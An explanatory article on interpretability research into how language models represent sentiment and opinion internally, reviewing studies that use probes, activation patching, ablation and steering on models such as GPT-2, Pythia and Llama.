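# How a language model's internal representation of sentiment relates to the opinions in the text it writes

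## Sentiment, opinion and how a language model writes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask such programs for restaurant tips, book reviews and assessments of policies, so much of the output praises or criticises something. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, have found patterns of numbers inside many models that vary with how positive or negative a text is. They have also shown that altering these patterns can change the output. How far the patterns account for the praise and criticism in ordinary fluent text is a separate, harder question.

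### What counts as an opinion

*Sentiment* is how positive or negative a piece of text is. *Valence* is a position on the scale from negative to positive, and the word applies to texts, single words and internal states. An imaginary restaurant review might say, "The food was superb, but we waited an hour and nobody apologised." Most readers would call the sentiment of this sentence mixed. That is correct but not very informative, because it leaves out that the diner praised the food and complained about the service.

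Keeping the praise and the complaint apart means recording what each is about. Liu (2017), in *Many Facets of Sentiment Analysis*, defines an opinion as a record with five entries: an entity, an aspect of that entity, the sentiment towards the aspect, the person who holds the opinion, and the time. The restaurant sentence yields two records:

| Entity | Aspect | Sentiment | Holder | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
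| the restaurant | food | positive | the diner | date of the review |
| the restaurant | service | negative | the diner | date of the review |

The *target* of an opinion is the thing it is about, such as a restaurant. An *aspect* is a part or quality of the target that people can judge separately, such as the food or service. An *expressed opinion* is an evaluation of a target or aspect that a reader can find in the text, regardless of what the model computed while writing it. The distinction between target and aspect matters when averaging scores, because a sentence that praises the food (+1) and criticizes the service (−1) averages 0, the same score as "The restaurant is on the corner."

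The complaint contains no negative adjective. It reports two events, and readers infer the judgement because they know how restaurants are supposed to work. Liu's textbook *Sentiment Analysis* gives a similar example of a car that broke down the day after its owner bought it. The sentence is factual, but readers can tell that the owner is unhappy. Such cases are common. *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training* (2021) found that 27.47% of the restaurant reviews in a standard benchmark used no opinion word about the aspect in question.

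The diner never mentions "service" or "staff" either. *GERestaurant* (2024), a collection of German restaurant reviews labelled with waiting times counted as service, contains 493 negative judgements of service, of which 177 don't name the aspect, compared with 69 of 583 positive judgements. Complaints about service in that collection were about three times as likely as compliments to leave the aspect unnamed. The same happens in feedback to companies. *Multi-domain Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Industry* (White and Shimorina, 2025) gives the example of a customer who only mentions frequent mandatory updates, which counts as a criticism of a phone app's usability.

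No single word carries the complaint. Change "apologised" to "minded" and most of it disappears, although neither word is an insult.

### Writing one token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them component by component. A transformer processes text as *tokens*, each a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The restaurant sentence takes about fourteen such steps, counting the comma and the full stop.

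The procedure has no separate step for choosing an opinion. If a model forms a verdict about the service before writing it, that verdict must be encoded somewhere in the numbers the model uses to predict the next token.

Those numbers are the model's *activations*. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Each token position has its own stream, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares to an addressable memory that the model's components read from and write to.

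Every layer has two kinds of component. A feed-forward network transforms the vector at a single position. *Attention heads* move information between positions, and they can only look backwards. At position *t*, a head computes a query from the current stream and compares it with a key from each position up to and including *t*. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight that position receives. The head then takes the weighted sum of another set of vectors, the values:

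output at *t* = Σ (weight of position *j*) × (value at position *j*), summed over all *j* ≤ *t*

and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at *t*. When the model processes "nobody", heads can in this way bring in information from "waited" and "hour", or from "superb".

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. If the prompt is "Overall, the restaurant was", the *logit difference* between "great" and "terrible" is the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible". A difference of 2 means that "great" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as "terrible" to be the next token.

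Experimenters like this measure because it reduces an evaluation to one number at one position. They can also break that number into parts. Every component adds to the same stream, and a linear map turns the stream into logits, so Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum of contributions from individual heads and feed-forward networks. A complaint spread over a clause has no single position to measure. The model produced "waited", "hour", "nobody" and "apologised" in separate steps, and it could have made the same complaint in entirely different words, so it is unclear which two tokens to compare.

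Later tokens depend on earlier ones through a store called the *KV cache*. To generate a new token, the model uses a query for only the newest position, but it uses the keys and values of every position so far. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that a program can keep the old keys and values and reuse them, which saves computation but uses more memory. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the cache holds them for all past tokens at every layer.

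Engineers introduced the cache for speed. For the study of opinions it matters because of what can travel through it. Whatever the model computed while it processed "superb" can reach later steps by two routes: through the token that the sampler picked next, which a reader can see, and through the stored keys and values, which a reader cannot. In ordinary use the visible text fixes the hidden store, because the same model given the same tokens computes the same keys and values. (The tokens include any instructions placed before the conversation, which the reader of a response may never see.)

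### Four meanings of "the model's sentiment"

Suppose the restaurant's manager pastes the review into a chatbot and asks for a reply to the diner. Someone who then refers to the model's sentiment could mean any of these:

- the sentiment of the text the model has read, which is the mixed review;
- the tone of the text the model is writing, probably warm and contrite;
- the evaluation of a particular target in that text, for instance a concession that the service was poor;
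- an internal evaluation that the reply may not show, such as a pattern in the activations that marks the diner as unreasonable.

The warm reply already contains a negative evaluation, so tone is a bad guide to opinion even before anyone looks inside the model.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model's internal representation of sentiment can differ between the text it is reading and the text it is about to write. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from stories that the model had written. The main axis along which these vectors differ is close to valence, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 45 emotions for which they had human ratings of pleasantness. They then wrote eight prompts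 in which the user's mood differed from the expected mood of the answer, such as one from a user delighted at having put a whole pension into cryptocurrency.

Readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings just before the reply began (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the emotional content of its first twenty tokens better (r = 0.87) than the readings on the user's message did (r = 0.59). Although eight prompts is a small set, the result is enough to show that the sentiment measured inside the model depends on where in the conversation one measures it.

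In sixteen scenarios of the same study, two people felt different emotions. When the text later referred back to the first person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. So the model can keep valence attached to the right person. But this valence reflected how someone felt, not an evaluation of how good someone or something is. For example, "The waiter was miserable" describes the waiter's mood and may or may not criticize the waiter.

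Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state that a character has but does not express, which is close to an internal evaluation that the text does not show. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something else. It identified hidden emotions with 76% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the fifteen options. But it failed on natural documents, where the passages with the strongest readings had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. They suggest that a lasting state, if one exists, may take a nonlinear form or be stored in the keys and values, where later tokens can retrieve it.

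Cached keys and values can carry such a state if someone puts it there. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) altered the cache for a passage without changing its text, which shifted a later choice in five of the seven models they tested. The same text can therefore accompany different internal valence. The experiment does not settle whether models develop such differences on their own, because identical text produces an identical cache when no one intervenes.

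None of the four findings can substitute for another. A model may represent a restaurant review as negative but write a neutral summary of it. It may also recommend against the restaurant in a cheerful tone. A signal that predicts tone may contain no information about whether the food or the service is at fault.

### Probes and interventions

The activations at one layer and position form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which a property such as sentiment varies. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on positive and negative passages, average the activations for each group, and subtract the negative average from the positive. Projecting a new activation onto the direction gives a single number, the reading. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports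 that one direction mostly captures sentiment in the models studied. However, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may miss the effects of tone and audience.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. They collect activations from texts with known labels, fit the probe, and test it on other labeled texts. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property, but as Ferrando and colleagues stress, it is not evidence that the model uses this information for its predictions.

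The information may also be shallow. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story-based method for emotions with averaged static word vectors, which assign each word the same numbers in every context. Emotions could still be decoded from these averages, including on new topics and in stories that never name the emotion. Vectors from the stories did better than vectors for the emotion words alone, but the emotion words alone accounted for much of the result. This is a serious problem for studying the targets of opinions, because an average of word vectors ignores word order and so is the same for "superb food, dreadful service" and "dreadful food, superb service".

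Evidence about causes requires an intervention. *Ablation* removes a component or direction from the computation to see what changes. Researchers replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, or they subtract only the part of the output that lies along a chosen direction. If the model's preference for "great" over "terrible" shrinks, the removed part was contributing to it. However, zeros can push the model into a state it never enters in normal use. Other components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small loss is weak evidence that the removed part did not contribute.

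*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of the model with the matching activation from another. For example, one run might process "The food was superb. Overall, the restaurant was" and the other the same text with "dreadful" in place of "superb". The experimenter copies the activation at one layer and position from the "dreadful" run into the "superb" run and measures the change in the logit difference. A large change shows that, for this pair of prompts, the prediction depends on information in that activation. The method requires prompts that line up position by position, and two freely written reviews stop lining up soon after they first differ.

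*Steering* adds a vector to the activations during generation to push the text towards a property. Adding a multiple of a sentiment direction at every step can turn a friendly review hostile, which shows that the direction can cause negative text. Steering alone cannot show whether the model relied on that direction when it wrote negative text unaided. Once the added vector has produced one harsh word, that word is part of the model's input at every later step, so the harshness that follows may come from the vector, the word, or both.

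## Interventions on a single predicted word

Causation is easiest to establish when the output is a single word, because researchers can then measure an intervention's effect as one logit difference. Much of the causal evidence about sentiment representations comes from experiments of this kind.

### Reviews and stories with the last word missing

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) built two sets of prompts from templates for *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the final version of a 2023 preprint. One movie review reads "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each review's adjective comes from a pool of 85 and its verb from a pool of eight, and the two always agree in sentiment. A model that has picked up the sentiment should continue with a word like "great" after a positive review and "terrible" after a negative one.

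The mood stories have two characters, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The measure compares "excited" with "nervous". This task is harder because the model has to match each character with the right attitude. The smallest model that could do it was Pythia-2.8b, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

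Many words would do as the conclusion of a movie review, so the logit difference for the reviews is an average over *n* positive and *n* negative words:

(1/*n*) × Σ (logit of positive word *i* − logit of negative word *i*)

Averaging makes the measure less sensitive to a model's habit of preferring "great" to, say, "good".

### A patching calculation

This example of patching uses the restaurant prompts from the previous section and invented numbers. The clean prompt calls the food "superb" and the corrupted prompt calls it "dreadful". The experimenter copies the layer 6 activation at the first full stop from the clean run into the corrupted run.

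| Run | Logit of "great" minus logit of "terrible" (invented) |
|---|---|
| clean | +3.0 |
| corrupted | −2.0 |
| patched | +0.5 |

The fraction restored is the distance that the patch moved the output, divided by the distance between the two unpatched runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.5

So one activation at a punctuation mark accounts for half of the difference between the two runs, enough to make "great" about 1.6 times as likely as "terrible".

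Tigges and colleagues also count how often a patch reverses the sign of the logit difference. The patch in the example would count as a success on that measure. A patch that reached only −0.5 would restore 0.3 of the difference but count as a failure. The fractions restored by separate patches don't have to sum to 1, because a model can hold the same information in two places, and restoring either one may be enough.

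An activation holds much more than sentiment, so an ordinary patch leaves it open which part of the activation did the work. *Directional* patching narrows this down. If *d* is a vector of length 1 that points along the sentiment direction, the new activation is

corrupted − (corrupted · *d*) *d* + (clean · *d*) *d*

This swaps the reading along *d* and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

### Fitting a direction and testing it

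There are several ways to get a direction for directional patching from the adjectives in the movie reviews. One is to take the difference between the two averages, as in the previous section. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the line between the cluster centres. Logistic regression fits a probe and uses its weights. Principal component analysis takes the direction along which the activations vary most. Unlike these methods, *distributed alignment search* uses the model's output. It adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it changes the logit difference as much as possible.

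In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.70 and nearly 1 (a random direction scored about 0). Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five are noisy estimates of a single direction. The methods agreed less in some other models, such as StableLM-3B, where the similarity between k-means and distributed alignment search was only 0.30.

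Tigges and colleagues then tested whether directions from the templates work on real sentences. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 10,662 one-sentence movie reviews with human sentiment labels for every phrase. They took phrases that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly and paired those with equal numbers of tokens, which gave 460 pairs. Each prompt ended with "Review Sentiment:", and they compared the model's predictions for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. The table gives the share of predictions that changed sign after patching along one direction in the best layer.

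| Direction from | Movie templates | Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| random choice | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The 100% in the first row is unsurprising, because distributed alignment search optimises almost exactly what the table measures. The 53.5% is more impressive, because the method was fitted only to templated reviews with a handful of adjectives, and the direction it found still reversed more than half of the predictions on phrases from real critics.

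But the directions from logistic regression and k-means did much worse on those phrases. Perhaps the direction that best separates positive words from negative ones is only roughly the direction the model uses. The optimised direction may also work partly by pushing activations into states the model never enters in normal use. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this risk and kept the simpler methods as a check. Allowing the search two or three dimensions instead of one lowered the share of reversed treebank predictions to 49.0% and 39.4% respectively. This supports the view that the part that carries over between tasks is one-dimensional, although other work argues that the direction varies with usage.

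### What the 76% and the 36% are shares of

Patching shows that the direction can change a prediction. To measure how much the model depends on it, Tigges and colleagues removed the direction from Pythia-2.8b at every token and every layer while the model classified treebank reviews. They report in a preprint that the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and that removing the direction only at commas eliminated 36% of its above-chance accuracy.

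The experiment used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% by construction. Guessing between two labels gives 50%. The accuracy above chance was therefore 50 percentage points, and both figures are shares of those 50 points:

- Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, a loss of 38 points, and 38/50 = 76%.
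- Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%, a loss of 18 points, and 18/50 = 36%.

The comma loss is 18/38, or about 47%, of the total loss, which is the "nearly half" in the preprint. The 36% is not a share of the 76%. The two losses come from separate runs, so the 47% compares two effects and doesn't strictly divide one effect into parts. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

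Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average comma activation reduced accuracy by 19 points, while removing only the sentiment direction reduced it by 18. For this task, then, nearly all the useful information the model stored at commas lay along that direction.

The published version adds a test on longer texts, 2,000 reviews from the film website IMDB, most of them several sentences long. Removing the direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the above-chance accuracy. The model still classified each review with a single word, but the sentiment it used was spread over a paragraph.

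### Sentiment stored at commas and names

Commas matter even though they have no sentiment of their own. Tigges and colleagues call this pattern the *summarization motif*. The model gathers sentiment from the words that express it, stores the result at a nearby neutral token, and retrieves it later.

The researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019. When the model completes "Conclusion: This movie is", some attention heads at the last token attend directly to the adjective and verb. Sentiment also reaches the last token indirectly. Two heads in layer 7 copy it from the adjective and verb to the second occurrence of "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 copy it from there to the last token. In total, nine heads make up the *circuit*, the set of components that together account for most of the model's performance on a task. When the researchers patched the circuit's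 inputs at the adjective and verb, they reversed 97% of predictions. Patching only along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3%, so the circuit also uses information that the direction doesn't capture.

The mood stories show why such storage is useful. To complete "John feels very", the model has to retrieve John's attitude toward parties and ignore the other character's. Heads in Pythia-2.8b did this largely by attending to the comma after the phrase about John.

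Tigges and colleagues compared the commas with the phrases before them by patching the value vectors at each. They froze the attention weights so that the heads could not attend less to a comma whose contents had changed. The table shows the change in the logit difference for four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Phrases and punctuation | Phrases only | Commas and full stops only |
|---|---|---|---|
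| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% |

In Pythia-2.8b the separate effects add up to the joint effect, and the paper concludes that half of the phrases' influence passes through punctuation. That conclusion doesn't apply as clearly to Qwen-7b, where the separate effects add up to only 68 of the joint effect's 145 points. More than half of the joint effect there appears only when both sets of values change together. Punctuation matters in every model tested, but there is no general figure for how much.

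The researchers also tested the effect of distance by inserting irrelevant sentences, such as ones about a character's hat, between the statement about parties and the end of the prompt. With no added text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 added tokens, the ratio was 1.15. This was a small test in one model, but it suggests that stored summaries may matter more in long texts, where the original words are far away. It also gives an example of valence being passed through the KV cache.

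### Words first, context later

"Not good" contains a positive word but expresses a negative judgement, so the model has to correct its initial interpretation of "good" somewhere. Tigges and colleagues measured sentiment across the layers of GPT-2 small on 27 short texts with negations such as "Don't doubt it". The sentiment reading at the negated word, measured along the k-means direction, changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of cases. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model starts with a word's usual sentiment and later adjusts it for context.

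Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, tested this order by patching each of the twelve layers in turn and measuring how the predicted sentiment changed. The predictions came from a probe on the final layer that classified the sentiment of held-out examples with 95% accuracy. The experiments therefore show which layers affect the sentiment a probe can detect, but not which layers affect what GPT-2 would write.

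The results support the idea that the model detects sentiment words in its early layers. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had the strongest effects in layers 0 to 3, mostly at the position of the word itself. These effects also varied little with the surrounding sentence. Hatua's measure of variation averaged 0.038 in these layers and 0.356 in later ones. Some of this stability follows from the architecture, because a token's representation in an early layer has passed through few layers that could add information from neighbouring tokens.

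To study context, Hatua built 8,000 sentence pairs covering negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and similar cases. In one kind of pair, the genre changes the meaning of a word, so "haunting" is praise for a horror film but probably not for a romantic comedy. Hatua tested three hypotheses about these cases and rejected all of them, though the evidence differs a good deal from one hypothesis to the next.

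He had predicted that the effects of context would peak in the middle layers (4 to 7). Instead, eight kinds of context peaked in layer 11, the last one, and the others peaked in layers 0 to 2. The middle layers still accounted for 39% of the total effect, more than the third they would get from an even split. The last four layers accounted for 46% and the first four for 15%. The probe may partly explain the late peak, since a change made just below the final layer has little processing left to weaken it.

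The next prediction was that different kinds of context would rely on different layers. Instead, 13 of 15 kinds had layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three. It is hard to square this with the finding that several kinds peak in layers 0 to 2, because a peak layer ought to be among the top three. (The paper also gives the number of kinds as 14 in some places and 15 in others.)

Hatua states the remaining hypothesis, "distributed processing", in two opposite ways. In the methods section he predicts that effects will concentrate in specific layers, and in the results section that they will spread across many. He found that importance rose steadily towards the last layer, which is evidence against an even spread but would support the first version. His work is decent evidence that GPT-2 registers sentiment words early, but the claim that a single late mechanism handles nearly all context needs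 a cleaner test.

### Asking about one aspect

The tasks so far have one right answer per text or per character. A sentence that praises the food and criticises the waiters has two, and the model must give the one the question asks for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Model Editing for LLM-based Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification*, studied where in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B this selection happens. The prompt gives a sentence and names an aspect, such as the food, and the model answers "positive", "negative" or "neutral".

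Instead of pairing opposite sentences, they added random noise to the vectors with which the tokens enter the model. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the probability of the correct answer came back:

indirect effect = P(correct, with noise and one restored activation) − P(correct, with noise)

Using noise doesn't require matched prompts, so it works on ordinary reviews. But the noise destroys all the information in the input, including which aspect the question is about. An activation that restores the answer may therefore carry the sentiment, the identity of the aspect, or both.

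Across 400 samples, the activations that restored the most were at the aspect word itself ("food", for example) in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 15. Li and colleagues then used this result to edit the model, training small changes to the attention weights in those layers and to the activation at the aspect word. The number of trained values was 0.006% of the model's parameter count. Average accuracy on four collections of reviews reached 87.6%, compared with 86.6% for the best standard training method they tried on the same model and 61.1% with no training.

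When the researchers edited only layers 10 to 15, average accuracy was 85.6%, close to the 86.2% they got by editing all layers. Accuracy was lower for the other blocks they tested, at 79.2% for layers 5 to 10, 78.5% for layers 15 to 20, and 62.1% for layers 20 to 25.

The evidence for the aspect word is weaker. On development data, editing at the aspect word gave 89.1%, compared with 85.3% at the last word and 83.2% at a random word in the middle of the input. If the edit could work only at the aspect word, a random word should have done far worse. One likely reason it didn't is that the changes to the attention weights affect every position, whichever word the other part of the edit targets. Li and colleagues had also adapted the model to the task before tracing it, so the location they found may partly result from that training.

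Even so, of the studies of a single predicted word, this one comes closest to capturing the structure of an opinion. It suggests that the model collects the evaluation of the food at the word "food", much as the movie circuit in GPT-2 collected sentiment at the word "movie".

### When the prompt changes

A model may classify a review correctly after one instruction and wrongly after another that means the same thing. Several of the same researchers later investigated why in *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into a large set of features with only a few active at a time. They identified a circuit for sentiment analysis and found that the model encoded the text's sentiment consistently across prompts, but that prompts differed in how strongly they activated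 the circuit. Amplifying the circuit's features during use improved results across datasets, prompt templates and languages, with no further training.

If this is right, a model can represent sentiment correctly and still give the wrong label, because a prompt that fails to activate the circuit leaves that information unused. The researchers say only that sensitivity to prompts "may stem from" weak activation. The improvement from amplification is good evidence that activation matters, but amplification could also help by strengthening a circuit that was already working normally.

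Other tasks may not rely on one circuit at different strengths. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on another one-word task, the circuit differs between prompt templates.

### Turning a review around

In all these experiments, the model continues with the same sentiment as the text it has read. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, prompted models to reverse the sentiment instead. A typical prompt is "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", which the model should continue with a word like "bad". The logit difference is the logit of the wanted word minus the logit of the original one. They studied GPT-2 in most detail and repeated parts of the analysis on Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B.

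They followed the prediction through the layers with the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if that layer were the last. Successful and failed cases in GPT-2 began to separate around layer 6. From there, they found two mechanisms with opposing effects.

The *transformation* mechanism starts at head 5 in layer 7. At the last token, this head places 57% of its attention on the label "Negative" in the example prompt and carries that information forward. The feed-forward networks in layers 8 and 9 respond to it, other heads bring in the word "good", and the combination raises the logit of "bad". The *preservation* mechanism consists mainly of heads 1 and 4 in layer 10. Head 1 places 54% of its attention on "good" and raises that word's logit.

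In a variant of the task, the prompt ends with "This movie is not", so the right answer is the original word, "good". Here one of these heads, head 1 of layer 10, *helps* the model to reverse the sentiment. It seems to copy the adjective, whatever that does to the sentiment of the sentence, so "preservation of sentiment" is a misleading description. The same doubt applies to any component that researchers have tested only with sentences where the word and the judgement agree.

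Nguyen and colleagues checked the mechanisms by multiplying the value vector that a head reads at a chosen position. Reversals succeeded more often when they amplified the label for the transformation head, and also when they used a negative multiplier on "good" for the preservation head. Doing both worked no better than amplifying the label alone. The circuits in the other models differed somewhat, and attention heads did more of the transformation in Pythia and Llama than in GPT-2.

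### Whose opinion, and whose words

Almost every prompt in these experiments already contains the opinion. A critic wrote the treebank review, and the model labels it. The story includes Jack's feelings about parties, and the model infers his mood at the gala. Even in the templated movie review, which the model continues in the first person, the speaker has already loved or hated the film before the model adds its word. The experiments therefore trace how a model carries an evaluation from the input to the output. A circuit that copies "incredible" into "great" doesn't explain how a chatbot recommends a restaurant when the user supplies no review. That evaluation has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from what the model learned about restaurants in training.

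The choice of answer words also limits the results. Suppose that after "Overall, the restaurant was" a model gives "great" a probability of 2% and "terrible" 0.3% (invented numbers again). The logit difference of about 1.9 clearly favors praise, but the model would write some other word, perhaps "busy" or "closed", nearly 98% of the time. Tigges and colleagues guarded against this in their treebank ablations by requiring the labels to be among the ten most likely tokens. That makes the labels plausible answers to the prompt "Review Sentiment:", but it doesn't show that the model would have expressed an opinion without that prompt.

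Two of the studies let a model write more than one word. Tigges and colleagues added the sentiment direction, multiplied by increasingly negative numbers, while GPT-2 small continued a single positive review, and the continuations became more negative according to GPT-4's labels. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-2 rewrite whole sentences from a version of the treebank so that a classifier would assign them the opposite sentiment. They amplified the head that attends to the label by factors of up to 1,024, which raised the success rate from under 50% to over 90% and changed the amount of rewriting by less than 10%.

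They could not repeat the intervention on the preservation heads because it requires knowing where the sentiment word is, and that position varies in real sentences.

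## Reading sentiment from activations

Probing is the easiest way to study sentiment in ordinary sentences. Patching requires matched prompts, and amplifying a head at a word requires knowing where the word is, but a probe requires neither. Probes also show in which layers a property is easy to read. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that emotion probes on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, did not improve significantly after layer 10.

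A probe can detect sentiment in a model's activations, but it can't show whether that information affects the text the model writes. Some of the studies below add an intervention, but the intervention doesn't always test the probe's result.

### One direction, and what it leaves out

Positive and negative reviews on a website differ in more than sentiment. If most complaints are about service and most compliments are about food, a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups will partly reflect the difference between service and food. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by keeping the event fixed. The researchers had GPT-4o invent neutral events and give each a good and a bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes its reservation times and either tells its guests clearly or leaves them confused and waiting. GPT-4o then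 wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different readers (specialists, the general public, children and peers). After filtering, 221 events remained, giving 3,536 texts.

For an event *s* and a tone or readership *u*, the *sentiment delta* is the difference between two activation vectors from the same layer:

Δ(*s*, *u*) = *h*(positive version) − *h*(negative version)

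Adding up the deltas from 155 of the events and rescaling the sum to length 1 gives the shared direction *B*. Whatever part of a delta does not lie along *B* is the residual:

*R*(*s*, *u*) = Δ(*s*, *u*) − (Δ(*s*, *u*) · *B*) *B*

The table shows median results across layers for 33 events not used to compute *B*. Activations were taken at the last token of each text.

| Model | Cosine between *B* and the average delta (tones) | Share of a single delta's squared length along *B* | Share of its length left without *B* |
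|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.957 | 0.244 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.953 | 0.192 | 0.898 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.975 | 0.301 | 0.833 |

One direction looks sufficient in the first column but minor in the last. Both results are correct, because averaging over many events cancels whatever is peculiar to each. The middle column is a squared cosine, so a typical single delta has a cosine of 0.44 to 0.55 with *B*, far above the value of about 0 for a random direction. But most of the difference between one satisfied and one dissatisfied account of the same Monday lies in other directions.

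The researchers argue that part of this remainder depends on tone and readership. They checked whether the residual from an unseen event lay closest to the average residual for its own tone. Guessing among four tones would be right 25% of the time. At the last token, accuracy was 33 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile for shuffled labels, and the margin for readership was 28 to 33 points. The residuals therefore contain information about usage, but this result doesn't show how much of the remainder is usage. A residual also contains whatever is specific to the event, such as a botched reservation, and to the words GPT-4o chose. The 83% to 90% in the table includes all of this.

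They also steered Llama towards a different tone while it wrote about an event. A judge model chose the steered text as the better match for the new tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and the event's outcome stayed positive or negative as requested in 150 of 152 texts. This is good evidence that the steering changes tone, but it doesn't test the residuals. The vector they added was the average difference between one tone and the others across positive and negative texts. Averaging cancels any effect of tone that depends on sentiment, which is the effect the paper is about. If anything, the experiment suggests that Llama can change tone and sentiment separately.

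Tigges and colleagues found that adding dimensions to their sentiment direction didn't make it better at reversing one-word predictions. The two findings are compatible, because one direction may be enough to choose between "Positive" and "Negative" while leaving out most of the difference between a compliment and a complaint. The omitted part is important for studying opinions because *B* is an average over restaurants, cinemas and everything else in the dataset, so it cannot contain the target of an opinion. If the activations record what was good or bad, that information must be in the residual or somewhere outside the deltas.

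### Judging a text and agreeing with it

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) argues that a model uses the same axis in its activations to classify a sentence's sentiment and to judge whether it agrees with the sentence.

Lu and colleagues found the axis with a value-judgement task. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and answered A for support or B for opposition, or gave a rating from 0 to 9. They chose 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often, and applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The resulting direction, the "judgement axis", accounted for 26.3% of the variance in layer 28 of 48, and readings along it correlated strongly with the model's choices (r = 0.892).

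The sentiment task had the same format but asked whether a news headline was positive or negative. Steering along the axis from the value statements also shifted these answers in the expected direction in all eight models tested. The axis does not only encode a preference for the first option, because steering worked both in the letter versions, where "support" and "positive" came first, and in the rating versions, where the negative end of the scale came first. Steering also changed the model's choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana".

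This is causal evidence that one vector can push both kinds of judgement. The evidence that the model *represents* them on one axis is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues derived a separate valence axis from 80 words that the model had classified as positive or negative, and report a correlation of 0.964 with the judgement axis. That figure compares the same words' readings on the two axes. The supplement gives the correlation between the axes themselves as 0.556, with a range of 0.33 to 0.68 across the eight models.

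Readings from two axes can agree closely even when the axes differ considerably. Suppose the words spread out five times as far along the valence axis as along the part of the judgement axis perpendicular to it, and that the two spreads are independent. Readings from axes with a similarity of 0.556 would correlate at about 0.96. The factor of five is only illustrative, but the words must spread out more along the valence axis, because it is defined as the direction in which they vary most. The same caution applies to the comparison with simple facts about alphabetical order, where the readings correlate at 0.995 and the axes have a similarity of 0.640.

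The axis plausibly tracks whether the model is about to give a favourable or unfavourable answer, whatever the question. Results from Gemma-2-9B, one of the weaker models, support this. It judged the order of letters correctly only 51% of the time. Readings from that task perfectly separated its own "right" answers from its "wrong" ones (an AUC of 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing), but separated true statements from false ones much less well (0.706).

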